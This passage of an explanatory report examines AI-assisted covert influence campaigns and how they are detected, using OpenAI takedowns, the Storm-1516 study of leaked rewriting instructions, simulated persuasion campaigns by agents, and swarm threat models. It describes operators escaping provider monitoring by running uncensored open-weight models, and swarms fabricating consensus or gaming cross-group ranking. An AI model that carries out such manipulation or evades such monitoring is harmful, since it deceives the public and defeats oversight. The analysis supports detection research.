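- **Language and working hours:** In the February publication, OpenAI traced a group that approached American officials and policy analysts to mainland China. Its members posed as a Hong Kong company but wrote their prompts in the simplified characters used on the mainland, mostly during business hours there.
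- **A common cause:** In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced a ban on accounts originating in Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

Working hours and writing habits are circumstantial evidence, because many unconnected people share them. They are more convincing alongside requests for fake identities or text that later appears on a platform. Some cases also involve OpenAI's own interests. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two clusters of accounts, likely from China, that took part in a debate in which OpenAI has a large commercial stake, so confirmation from someone without that stake would be valuable.

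There is much less evidence about campaigns' reach than about their activity. OpenAI found that some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. It attributes the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. A provider can therefore catch a campaign before it has an audience, but the number of generated posts is a poor measure of the campaign's influence.

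Each company can monitor only its own service. After ChatGPT refused to help plan the operation against the prime minister, the operators apparently used another tool. Olejnik points out that operators can avoid company monitoring by running an open-weight model themselves. Monitoring also requires a company to examine its users' drafts, including those of dissidents and other people with good reasons for secrecy.

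### A campaign reconstructed from its mistakes

Investigators can sometimes recover an operator's instructions from the published text. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) does this for part of Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that spread stories through CopyCop, a network of imitation news sites. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and Insikt Group, the research arm of the security company Recorded Future, had already exposed the campaign in 2025. The study therefore shows how the campaign produced its text, but not how investigators might have discovered the campaign.

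The researchers collected 2,646 French articles from 84 of the sites. They used a language model to search the articles for traces of the instructions used to generate them, and found at least one trace on each of 50 sites. In 81 articles, the text was written in an assigned role, such as an expert with more than 30 years' experience. Another 115 included comments on the writing task, such as a note that the original article did not mention France's president, Emmanuel Macron. A further 42 contained stray English.

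One article began with a checklist of ten instructions, each followed by a note on how the model had carried it out. The model had to rewrite an existing article in French, remove references to other media, condemn Macron and the Ukrainian leadership, and write positively about Vladimir Putin. The checklist is unusually direct evidence of framing, because the article alone would have shown that it favoured Putin but not that somebody had ordered this.

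Such evidence is easy to find but also easy to remove. An operator who searched each article for the word "instructions" before publishing it would have caught the checklist. The three kinds of traces together account for only 238 articles, or 9 percent of the collection. That count is approximate, because nobody checked the model that searched for the traces against human judgements. One of the English examples, an invitation to subscribe by email, could have come from a site's blogging software.

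Icard and colleagues also compared the collection with 2,385 articles by human journalists on similar topics from the same year.

| Measure | French press | Campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of sentences with a quotation | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Objectivity score (0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Articles sharing over half their sentences with another | 2.5% | nearly 10% |

The scarcity of quotations fits the instruction not to mention other media, and the repeated sentences fit a process that rewrites existing material. But the researchers acknowledge that the two collections differ in authorship, purpose and type of publisher at once. An opinionated local blog might also quote few people and score low on objectivity. These measures describe a known campaign well, but nobody has shown that they can identify a campaign among thousands of honest websites.

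The team then tried to identify the language model that had written the articles, using the idea that a model changes less when it rewrites machine-written text than when it rewrites human text. The measure of similarity between an original and its rewritten version is

1 − (number of single-character edits) / (length of the longer text)

A score of 1 means the two texts are identical. Insikt Group suspected three models from Meta's Llama 3 family, and all three changed the campaign's articles less than the journalists' articles. But so did two models that nobody suspected, Mistral and its relative Zephyr, and Mistral showed the largest difference. Of two other unsuspected models, Qwen showed no significant difference and Gemma showed the opposite pattern. The results are therefore consistent with the campaign having used Llama, but they don't rule out Mistral or Zephyr. The test was also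 slow, taking an average of 95.5 hours per model on a powerful graphics processor.

If Insikt Group is right, the operators ran uncensored versions of Llama on their own machines. In that case, no AI company would have seen the ten instructions, and the model would have been unlikely to refuse them. The instructions became public only because the operators published some of the model's output without reading it carefully.

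### Operations that nobody exposed

A case can show that a detection method worked once, as OpenAI's access to users' requests did with Rybar, or failed once, as the moderators' vigilance did on Change My View. It can't show how often the method works, which would require knowing how many operations went undetected.

The known cases may also give a false picture of the typical operator. Suppose there are 100 careless and 100 careful operations, and investigators expose 80 of the careless ones and 5 of the careful ones. Then 94 percent of the known operations are careless, although only half of all operations were. A detector trained on those 85 cases would mainly find operations with mistakes such as pasted instructions and poor secrecy.

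Counts by country have the same weakness. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covers ten cases, including influence attempts that may be linked to Russia and Iran and comment spam apparently from the Philippines. A country could appear often in such a list because it runs many operations, its operators favour ChatGPT, or investigators know their habits best.

The Zurich experiment is a rare exception because the operators eventually identified all their accounts, which makes it possible to calculate recall. Reddit's filters caught 62 percent of the accounts, even though the company missed the campaign as a whole. But this result comes from one group of academics who had no need to stay hidden for years. A professional operator might have learned from the first few bans and changed how it set up its accounts.

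## Simulations and measures of the discourse as a whole

A campaign that leaves no recognisable trace in any message or account may still change the debate. Some researchers therefore propose monitoring the debate as a whole, including the mix of opinions, the topics people discuss and how much they appear to agree. In the hospital debate, an analyst could track the share of comments that support the closure and investigate a sudden rise. The analyst needs no list of suspects, but has to know how the share would have changed without a campaign.

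### Eighty agents among two hundred

Researchers can answer that question by running a simulation once with a campaign and once without. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, did this with 200 agents that played ordinary users. A language model wrote each agent's posts from a profile based on a real Reddit user. The profile set the agent's initial stance and its openness to persuasion, which was based on how much the real user's stance had varied. The agents replied to one another's recent posts for 50 rounds. In the version with a campaign, 80 more agents joined and always argued against the initial majority.

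| Topic | Stance the 80 agents promoted | Share holding it without them | Share holding it with them | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Against | 7.5% | 20.0% | +12.5 |
| Capitalism | Against | 2.0% | 35.2% | +33.2 |
| Feminism | Against | 0.0% | 0.5% | +0.5 |
| Brexit | In favour | 8.0% | 29.5% | +21.5 |

These changes are in percentage points, although He and colleagues write them with a percent sign. On abortion, 40 of the 200 ordinary agents ended up opposed with the campaign, compared with 15 without it.

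The team then varied the campaign on the abortion topic. Adding 5 or 20 campaign agents had no detectable effect, but adding 40 did. With 80 agents that posted only every eighth round, opinions stayed close to those in the version without a campaign. In a smaller group of 50, a single campaign agent raised the share against from 10.4 to 42.9 percent when everyone could see its posts. In this simulation, a campaign's visibility could matter more than its number of accounts.

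He et al. explain the differences between topics by the strength of the existing consensus, which they call weak for capitalism and strong for feminism. Their figures don't fit this explanation, because without the campaign more agents favoured capitalism (89.4 percent) than feminism (79.5 percent).

Some of the differences may be due to chance. The paper does not give the number of runs, but every percentage in its results for the four topics corresponds to a whole number of agents out of 200 (or 199 for capitalism), as one would expect if each version was run once. The results on persistence are also hard to reconcile. When the 80 agents left after round 30, opposition to abortion ended 5.5 points above the level without a campaign. He and colleagues describe this as equivalent to keeping the agents until the end, but keeping them had raised opposition by 12.5 points in the main experiment.

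The team validated two parts of the simulation. Five language models labelled the stance of real Reddit posts and matched the human labels 81 to 96 percent of the time. The simulated users adopted their assigned stances better than a baseline did (F1 of 0.68 compared with 0.39), and their changes of stance over time were closer to those of the real users. But neither check shows that people would react to 80 covert opponents as these agents did. The paper doesn't name the model used for the agents, and language models can be easy to sway, as the tests of language-model judges showed.

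### Influence that appears only in the aggregate

He and colleagues argue that each message in such a campaign looks organic and that the influence appears only in the overall distribution of opinions. If so, detectors that score messages, accounts or groups would all fail. The team did not test any detectors, and instead cites as support the close match between the models' stance labels and people's. That match shows that software can recognise which side a post is on, but it has no bearing on whether anyone can recognise who wrote it.

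The 80 agents might have been easy to find, because each one defended the same position for 50 rounds. A detector that compares the meaning of posts could have linked them, unless the simulated users also sounded alike, which is why the detectors failed on the simulated Telegram.

Measuring the overall distribution has a problem of its own, because an outside observer would count the campaign's accounts along with everyone else's. If each of the 280 accounts in the abortion debate counts once, the share against is

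(40 + 80) / 280 = 43 percent

Had the campaign persuaded nobody, the share would still be

(15 + 80) / 280 = 34 percent

The observer would see opposition rise from 7.5 to 43 percent, and the campaign's own accounts would make up about three quarters of that rise. To separate these accounts from people who changed their minds, the observer would have to identify the fake accounts, which measuring the whole debate was meant to avoid.

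Simulated opinions can also shift together without a campaign. Di Marco and colleagues cite studies in which language-model agents developed shared conventions and biases simply by interacting. In *Scientists Created an Entire Social Network Where Every User Is a Bot* (Tangermann, 2025), Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam discusses a simulated platform whose users were all GPT-4o. The platform became polarised, and none of the six remedies he and Maik Larooij tried worked well. Törnberg acknowledges that such models have many biases and limitations, but thinks they imitate human behaviour more plausibly than before.

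The belief simulation is best read as its authors present it, as a proof of concept. It suggests hypotheses worth testing on people, such as that visibility matters, but it does not estimate how far 80 accounts could move a real debate.

### Fabricated consensus

The best-known warning about such campaigns is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science* by 22 researchers. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying their wording, adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision and can work across platforms.

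The central danger they describe is fabricated consensus. A swarm places personas in many separate communities, where each expresses the same view in the local style and likes the others' posts. Readers believe unconnected people have reached the same conclusion and adjust their opinions to what seems to be the norm. Some then sincerely repeat the claim. As with averaged scores, agreement is good evidence only if the judgements are independent, so the contractor's thirty notes should count for no more than one.

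Schroeder and colleagues describe their claims about harm as conditional, and their article reports no new measurements. One of their examples is also a reason for caution. In the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that human operators were slow and expensive, and that AI removes those limits. But cheaper posts will not necessarily reach a wider audience.

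Other writers also consider the effects uncertain. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can make foreign campaigns larger and better, but says it is still unclear whether they influence public opinion. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines the risks for Africa, recommends treating swarm-like behaviour as a matter of degree, so that researchers can test which features make a campaign influential. It also recommends testing detectors separately for each language and dialect, with the help of local speakers.

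The *Science* article makes three main proposals for detecting swarms or making them harder to run:

- **Continuous detection.** Platforms would monitor live traffic for coordination that is unlikely to arise by chance, and the public could see audits of the results. Nobody would have to rule on whether a post is true. Schroeder and colleagues concede that real grassroots movements also come in bursts and that attackers could train swarms to imitate them.
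- **Verification that protects privacy.** A cryptographic credential could show that an account belongs to a real person without revealing who it is. But millions of people lack identity documents, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. The contractor could also pay thirty real people to post.
- **An observatory.** Universities, civil society groups and international bodies would agree on standards of evidence, share data in a form that protects privacy and publish verified incident reports.

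An observatory could make case reports easier to compare, but it would still cover only operations that somebody had noticed. The article also proposes labelled counter-messages from defensive AI agents, but calls this perhaps the most dangerous of its measures, since a government could use it to suppress dissent.

### Four years of German Twitter

Researchers can already measure some properties of a real debate over long periods. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (Lasser, Herderich and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1.15 million German tweets from 2015 to 2018, which formed 130,127 discussion trees. Each tree was a tweet by a news organisation, journalist, blogger or politician and all the replies below it.

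The team tracked hate speech, toxicity, extreme speech and the presence of extreme speakers. It measured toxicity as the average of five Perspective scores. For hate speech, it trained its own classifier, which had an AUC of 0.87 on 900 test tweets. At least three of four annotators had agreed on the label for each test tweet, so the classifier would probably do worse on disputed tweets.

Two organised groups were active in these debates. Reconquista Germanica supported the far-right party AfD, and Reconquista Internet formed to oppose it. A program measured extremity by comparing each tweet with the language of known members. Between 25 and 30 percent of tweets resembled the language of the first group, and 13 to 22 percent resembled that of the second. These figures don't measure how many tweets the groups wrote, because a sincere voter with the same views may use the same words.

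The researchers also asked what kinds of tweets preceded more or less hate, and they did so at three levels. For single replies, they looked at cases where one user wrote a tweet, a second replied and the first wrote again. They compared similar cases in which the second user had replied in different ways. For 3,569 longer discussions, and for the 1,461 days as a whole, they used models that predict hate from its own recent level and from other features of the debate. A simplified version for days is

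*h*(today) = *a* + *b* × *h*(yesterday) + *c* × *x*(yesterday)

where *h* is the level of hate and *x* is, say, the share of tweets that state an opinion without insults. Suppose *b* is 0.6 and *c* is −0.1. If *x* rises by 10 points and stays there, hate falls by 1 point the next day. Because each day's level carries over into the next, the eventual fall is *c*/(1 − *b*) times the rise, or 2.5 points.

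Plain opinions without insults tended to precede less hate at all three levels (the next tweet, the discussion and the day). Sad tweets preceded more hate in the next tweet, but slightly less over whole discussions and days. Tweets expressing hope or pride preceded less extreme speech in the next tweet, but often more hate later in the discussion and on later days, perhaps because people used them to rally their own side. An analyst who saw only daily totals could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about how people respond to one another.

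The four indicators rose together during the 2015 refugee crisis and again after the autumn 2017 election. They dipped briefly in 2018, after Reconquista Internet appeared in late April, but there were also mass street protests that summer. The daily figures cannot show which of the two, if either, caused the dip. Lasser and colleagues state that models of this type do not establish causes.

None of these indicators measures covert manipulation. 10a Labs tried to measure it directly by having a language model label 228,684 posts on Moltbook. The model labelled 3.7 percent as toxic and 12.9 percent as manipulative. The manipulative label covers rhetoric such as flattery and appeals to fear, which can be sincere. Human reviewers disagreed with the model most often on this label, and 10a Labs warns that it may be too broad. Counting accounts instead of posts can also give a very different result,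 because coordinated spam on Moltbook peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute, or 2 percent of the whole collection.

Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, estimates whether each message is AI-generated and then combines the estimates by time, user and topic. The method recovered clear patterns from synthetic campaigns, and in data from the 2024 American election it detected growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. However, the growth in AI text isn't clear evidence of campaigns, because ordinary people were also starting to write with AI.

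### Separating a campaign from the news

An unusual shift in a debate can have causes other than manipulation. A scandal may give people a good reason to reconsider. A platform may change its ranking so that different posts reach the top. In Törnberg and Larooij's simulation, showing posts in chronological order spread attention more evenly but also made extreme content more prominent. Honest campaigners may have persuaded people, or the classifier used to measure the debate may have changed, as Perspective did in 2022.

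People can even explain a shift that never happened. After strikes on data centres of the Russian company Yandex, viral posts claimed that Russian bots supporting the AfD, the MAGA movement and Reform UK had gone silent. Graphika examined the claims in *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* and found no notable decline in activity. Readers who already suspected that Russian bots were at work could easily mistake an ordinary lull in posting for proof.

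To attribute a shift to a campaign, an analyst first needs a baseline, a record of the debate before the campaign began. In a recent example, Patrick Warren, Darren Linvill and their co-authors at Clemson University studied 11 invented stories about corruption by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, which the Russian operation Storm-1516 had spread through paid influencers on social media. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), Warren and Linvill explain that each story contained something people had not previously associated with Zelenskyy, such as a yacht or Cartier jewellery.

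The team measured what share of the posts on X that mentioned Zelenskyy also contained the telltale word. In the weeks before the yacht story appeared, the share was practically zero. In the week after a story's release, about 8 percent of all posts about Zelenskyy concerned it, on average. News or a ranking change could have helped a story spread, but could not have produced one that the operation had made up.

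This is strong evidence that the operation changed what people talked about, but much weaker evidence that it changed what they believed, because people who mock the story also mention the yacht. The researchers also chose well-documented stories, which may have spread further than the operation's failures. The method depends on distinctive words, but the contractor's notes about the hospital repeat an argument about savings that residents were already making, so the baseline would not be zero.

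In that situation the analyst also needs a comparison group. Suppose that support for the closure rises from 20 to 32 percent of comments on the town's forum after the notes appear. A neighbouring town uses the same hospital and reads the same newspaper, but the contractor didn't post there, and support on its forum rises from 20 to 27 percent. The estimated effect of the notes is

(32 − 20) − (27 − 20) = 5 percentage points

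The other 7 points probably reflect the news. This calculation, called difference-in-differences, is valid only if support would otherwise have risen by the same amount in both towns. The analyst also has to leave out the contractor's own comments, or the estimate will count them as if they came from people who had been persuaded.

Records of who saw the notes would strengthen the case. If support rose just as much among residents who never saw them, the notes probably didn't cause the rise, unless the argument reached those residents second-hand. But comparing readers with non-readers can mislead, because residents who follow the debate closely see more notes and more news. A platform could remove this bias if its feed had randomly shown the notes to some users and not others.

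None of this identifies who is responsible. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* sets out a framework for attribution that combines technical evidence, such as shared web infrastructure, with evidence about an operation's behaviour and political context. The framework also includes a legal and ethical assessment and a statement of confidence. An aggregate shift in the discourse could prompt an investigation of this kind.

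Outside researchers often lack the data for even the first steps. Lasser and colleagues collected whole discussions with their own program because Twitter's official interface could not supply them, but the collection stopped in early 2019 when Twitter redesigned its pages. OSoMe's *Annual Report* (2026), from Indiana University's social media observatory, describes increasing barriers to data. The Clemson team worked around this problem with commercial tools that count posts without revealing most of their text. These counts are enough to track the use of a new word, but they don't show who saw which posts.

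### The European duty to assess risks

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes monitoring public debate partly a legal duty. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess, at least once a year, any actual or foreseeable negative effects of their services on "civic discourse and electoral processes". They must consider how their ranking systems and inauthentic use of the service contribute to these effects, and take reasonable measures to reduce the risk.

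The act does not specify an indicator for the health of civic discourse. In the first public reports, which appeared in late 2024, platforms generally rated how likely and how severe each risk was and described their countermeasures. These ratings are judgements about risk and cannot show whether hidden campaigns shifted a particular debate. Enforcement figures are also ambiguous, because a platform may remove more fake accounts when manipulation increases or its detectors improve.

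Independent auditors must check every year whether the platforms comply with the act. A platform can pass the audit by carrying out its assessment properly, even if nobody has measured the effect of any campaign. The act's rules on data access may be more useful for measuring such effects, since they let approved researchers request internal data to study these risks, possibly including records of exposure.

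### Ranking by agreement across groups

A platform can also make a fabricated majority less useful without identifying who is behind it, for example by ranking contributions higher when people who usually disagree with each other approve of them.

Suppose 60 supporters and 40 opponents of the hospital closure vote on a comment about savings. If 54 supporters and 10 opponents approve, the comment has 64 percent approval overall. A ranking by cross-group agreement could use the lower of the two groups' approval rates, which is the opponents' 25 percent. If the contractor adds 30 accounts that pose as supporters and approve the comment, overall approval rises to 72 percent, but the cross-group score stays at 25 percent.

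X uses a more elaborate version for Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate explanations that appear below misleading posts. Its basic model predicts each rating as

average rating + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The program estimates the viewpoints from patterns in past ratings, so nobody has to declare a party. If only one side finds a note helpful, the last term explains most of the approval and the estimated quality stays low, so a note scores high only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful.

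This method can misrank statements even when nobody manipulates it. An accurate statement ranks low if one camp refuses to accept it, while a comfortable error that both camps share can rank high. A patient operator can also manipulate the ranking. If the contractor's thirty accounts spend some months posing as opponents of the closure before approving the comment about savings, approval among apparent opponents rises from 10 of 40 (25 percent) to 40 of 70 (57 percent). Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to similarly place personas on both sides of a divide to create the appearance of agreement across it.
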